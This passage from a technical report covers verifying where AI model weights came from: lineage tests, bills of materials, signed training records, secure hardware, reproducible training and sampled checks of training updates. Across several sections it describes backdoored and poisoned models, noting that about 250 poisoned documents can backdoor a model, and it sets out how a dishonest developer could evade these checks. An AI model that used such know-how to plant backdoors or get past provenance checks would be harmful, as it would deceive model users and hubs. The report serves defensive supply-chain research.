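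Checking everything would also be a lot of work for each user, because one npm package can bring in dozens of others. SLSA suggests that a trusted organisation could do the checks and publish a single signed summary. A registry could do this well, because it already has a record of how each package's earlier versions were uploaded.

Some developers want authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. InfoQ reports that npm has resisted this for a decade, arguing that it would deter contributors. One commenter objected that a compromised build system would also sign malicious packages, which is true if the build system holds the key. If a maintainer had to sign each release on a separate device, the TanStack and AsyncAPI attackers could not have produced a valid signature just by controlling the workflow. The axios attacker, who controlled the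 maintainer's computer, might still have obtained one.

Neither the safetensors format nor the Agent Skills format requires a signature, so a hub that wanted signatures would have to require them itself. An MCP server distributed through npm or PyPI can carry the same attestations as any other package. The operator of a remote MCP server could sign its list of tools to show who wrote it, but the signature, like a hash, would not reveal changes to the server that leave the list the same.

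## Tracing the origin and training of model weights

A valid signature on a program can lead a reviewer to more evidence than one on a model. If the program also has a build attestation, the reviewer can find the source code identified there, read it and rebuild the program. A model has no source code that explains its weights. They come from training data, which may run to billions of words that the user rarely sees, and from a computation that can take many processors weeks. Even someone who reran the same training program on the same data might not get the same weights.

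Users therefore have to work out a model's history from other evidence. From weakest to strongest, that evidence can be the model author's own statement, a statistical test of the weights, a signed record of the training, or a rerun of some or all of the training.

### What the author states

Hugging Face's base_model field lets authors name the model they fine-tuned, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 2,751,212 models on the hub in March 2026 and found usable information about the base for only 25.8%. Even among the top fifth by downloads, 54.3% had none. Few of the models without this information can have been trained from scratch, because fine-tunes made up 99.6% of the hub's models by 2025.

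An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automated tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, 25% gave training settings, and 0.2% (211 lists) had a description that was more than placeholder text.

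The training information field was empty in every list. This may be partly due to the tool, which also left the fields for intended use and ethical considerations empty for every model. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method could affect which fields appear.

These statements take little effort to produce, but a dishonest author can name the wrong base model, leave out a dataset or invent one. The statements could still get a perfect completeness score, because the score counts filled fields without checking whether their contents are true.

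A model's name, size or configuration file sometimes contradicts its developer's account of its origin. In September 2026, the Saudi company HUMAIN announced its M3 model as a "100% Saudi Model", according to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026). After readers noticed that it had the same name and size as the Chinese company MiniMax's M3, the man who had announced it acknowledged that HUMAIN had built on MiniMax's model. In March 2026, developers found DeepSeek's name in the configuration file of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model, within hours of its release. Signs of origin in a model's weights are harder to remove than those in a configuration file, which is easy to edit.

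### Testing whether one model came from another

Developers usually start training a new model from random weights. Two models with different random starts end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they are trained on the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes a base model's weights only slightly, so they remain recognisably similar to the originals.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units, whose order is arbitrary. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate how likely it is that a resemblance between two models is due to chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model derives from the other, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on, whereas the units of unrelated models pair in random order. Among 210 pairs of models, the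 test correctly identified all 69 related pairs.

Someone who deliberately alters the weights can defeat this test. Zhu and colleagues offer a second test that withstands such changes and can compare models with different designs, but unlike the first, it does not give exact probabilities.

*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between two models on a scale from 0, for models with equivalent weights, to about 1.57, for unrelated models. The table shows the median distance for several types of relationship.

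| Relationship | Pairs | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes | 59 | 0.14 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 32 | 0.15 |
| Model before and after long further training on general text | 9 | 1.44 |
| Model and the teacher whose outputs it learned from | 4 | 1.57 |
| Independent models from different developers | 2,625 | 1.57 |

Spanner recognised 82 of 83 parent-child pairs (98.8%) at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs. It missed Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by cutting down a larger model and then training it on the outputs of other models. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another would cost about $30 in computing, excluding download time.

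At a 1% false positive rate, a hub that compared one upload with 1,000 unrelated models would get about ten false matches, so it should look for the closest match instead of accepting every model below the threshold.

Ritch also checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two of the labels named models that appeared unrelated. Others named a model from the right family, but the weights were closer to a different member of it. Eight fine-tunes listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their weights differed from it by about 9.5% and from Qwen3-1.7B-Base by only 0.09%. A vetter who subtracted the listed parent's weights to look for a backdoor would get a difference about 100 times too large, most of it from Qwen's own training.

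Bin Adil and Aamir's tool checks which base model another model was derived from. It takes about two minutes on a laptop because it reads only 100 to 300 MB of a model that would take 15 GB to download in full. In a test of 15 models against eight possible bases, it found the right parent for all 13 models that had one and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. The false positive rate could still be as high as 2.8% per comparison, and a normal scan has more chances to produce a false match because it compares the model with 37 bases.

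The same tool can estimate the proportions in which parent models were combined to make a merged model. Merging usually takes a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the tool calculates which proportions best reproduce the merged weights. For one merge with published proportions, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. This could help a vetter separate the changes in a merged model, provided the tool has data on all the parents.

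If a model is available only through an online service, a tester can compare its answers with another model's instead of comparing their weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. If they agree more often than unrelated models do, the tester infers that they are related. On more than 600 models, the test had 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall, but the paper assumes that nobody is trying to evade the test.

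Weight tests also usually cannot tell which of two related models came first, a limitation that *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) acknowledges in its own method. They cannot detect distillation either, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs. The new model may learn some of the original's bad behaviour even though their weights look unrelated.

A similarity score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (July 2025) reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that Huawei's model appeared to derive from Alibaba's. Huawei denied it. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which are roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

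Even a perfect lineage test would pass a backdoored fine-tune whose stated base model is correct. The test is more useful for identifying which base model's weights to subtract from the fine-tune's, or for tracing models derived from a base that has turned out to be poisoned.

### Signed records and secure hardware

A developer can sign a record containing hashes of the base model, training data, training program and final weights. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that produces a signed bill of materials during training. But a dishonest developer could train on one dataset and sign the hash of another.

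Secure hardware can provide evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware signs a hash of the loaded software, and anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this process. If the program also hashes its data and the weights it produces, the record links the software, data and weights.

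Large models train on graphics processors (GPUs), which gained this protection only recently. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the secure mode of NVIDIA's H100 left the GPU's own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, and the next generation fixed both problems. For older GPUs, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model's state in a small secure processor. An ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations, and the secure processor repeats a random sample of them to check the results.

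Checking the hardware's signature takes little time. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for the whole process. The main overhead comes from encrypting data that moves between processors while the job is running. Developers also need hardware that supports this encryption.

The record is only as reliable as the hardware. According to *OVIG* (2026), the guarantee holds only if the isolation is not broken and nobody extracts secrets through indirect signals such as timing. Even if the hardware works perfectly, the developer may have given it poisoned data.

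### Why repeated training gives different weights

Repeating the training is a more direct check than trusting a record of it, but an honest repeat can produce different weights, partly because computers round numbers and so the order of additions can change a total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

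GPUs split large sums into parts and calculate them at the same time. Different GPUs, or the same GPU at different times, may combine the parts in different orders, which can slightly change the result. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these differences can accumulate until the final weights and the model's behaviour differ. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a case in which the same training run on different platforms produced a 2.9% difference in accuracy.

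A mismatch therefore does not prove that the developer lied. Verifiers have several ways to allow for honest differences:

- *Verde* (2025) makes different hardware perform the operations in the same order, so honest runs match exactly.
- Another method, which *Hawkeye* describes, rounds intermediate results so that small differences disappear before they build up.
- *SciCheck* (2026) replays a few steps from a saved point and accepts small differences.

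The last method needs a tolerance wide enough for honest runs, and a dishonest developer could hide changes smaller than that.

The random starting weights matter more than rounding. *SciCheck* points out that two honest runs with different starting weights reach different but equally valid results, so a verifier needs the original starting weights to get a match. A full fine-tune is easier to repeat because it starts from a known base, but the verifier still needs the data in the same order.

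### Checking a sample of the steps

Repeating a whole training run takes about as much computing as the original. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that instead checks a random sample of the weight updates by recalculating them. For each update, the system records fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after. It signs these records and links them in a chain, so the weights at the end of one update must match those at the start of the next.

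The chance of catching a developer who falsifies updates is calculated the same way as the chance of finding a rare trigger with random test prompts. If the system checks 1% of updates, it has a 10% chance of catching a developer who falsified 10 updates, a 63% chance with 100 and a 95% chance with 300.

In Liu and Sharma's tests, checking 1% of updates almost always detected added, removed or substituted data when the amount was what earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But they spread the altered data evenly through the training, and detection would be less likely if fewer updates were affected. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

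An older statistical method looks for signs that a model learned the declared data in the declared order. It often misses added data, because a model trained on extra examples has still learned the declared ones.

Liu and Sharma's system also relies on a program on the developer's own machine to sign the records. The program runs in a disguised form, and the researchers assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it. A developer who did either could sign a false record.

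A cryptographic proof avoids that assumption because it can show that every update followed correctly from the committed data and weights, without revealing either. The obstacle is computing time. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-parameter model would need up to 12 minutes per update, or about 81 days for 10,000 updates. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with adapters, because training them changes so few weights.

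### Poisoned data in an honest record

These checks all test whether the developer trained the model as declared. If the declared data is poisoned, training the model as declared will produce a backdoored model and an accurate record of how it was made. The developer may not know that the data is poisoned.

An attacker may need to control very little of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly the same as the models and datasets grew, and they saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data.

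If 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each are enough to backdoor a model, an attacker would need to supply only about 0.004% of the tokens in the smallest dataset and 0.0001% of those in the largest. If every document in the largest dataset were 1,000 tokens long, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and might not recognise it.

An accurate training record becomes more useful once someone has identified the poisoned data. Liu and Sharma's records let a verifier check whether a training run used a particular example. A hub with such records could find the models trained on the poisoned data and use lineage tests to look for models derived from them.

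### What an adapter's records exclude

Suppose a law firm buys an adapter for reviewing contracts. The seller names the base model, gives a hash of the training data and supplies a log of 2,000 updates. The table shows what each item contributes.

| Evidence | What the firm can do | Attack it excludes | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named base | Download the base from its publisher and check the signature | A tampered copy of the base from the seller | A backdoor in the genuine base or in the adapter |
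| Data hash | Ask for the data and compare the hashes | Showing the firm a cleaned-up version of the hashed data | Training on other data, or poison in the hashed data |
| Training log | Look for gaps and contradictions | None, because the seller could have invented a consistent log | All the attacks on the adapter |
| All three, plus the data and saved states | Replay every update and compare the result with the delivered adapter | Undeclared data, and changes made after training | Poison in the declared data, a backdoor in the base, or changes within the tolerance |

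The hash is of little immediate use if the seller refuses to share the data. It could still matter in a later dispute, because the seller could not present a different dataset as the original.

Replaying the log requires the adapter's saved states, including the random starting values. These files are small, and training an adapter takes much less compute than training its base, so the firm may be able to replay all 2,000 updates. Checking only 1% would save little, and if the seller had used undeclared examples in 20 updates, the firm would have only an 18% chance of catching any of them.

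The firm would still have to check the declared data for poisoned examples. If the adapter was trained on a few thousand contract clauses, lawyers could read them all and question any odd answers. They could not check the base model's training data this way, because it is far larger and probably unavailable.
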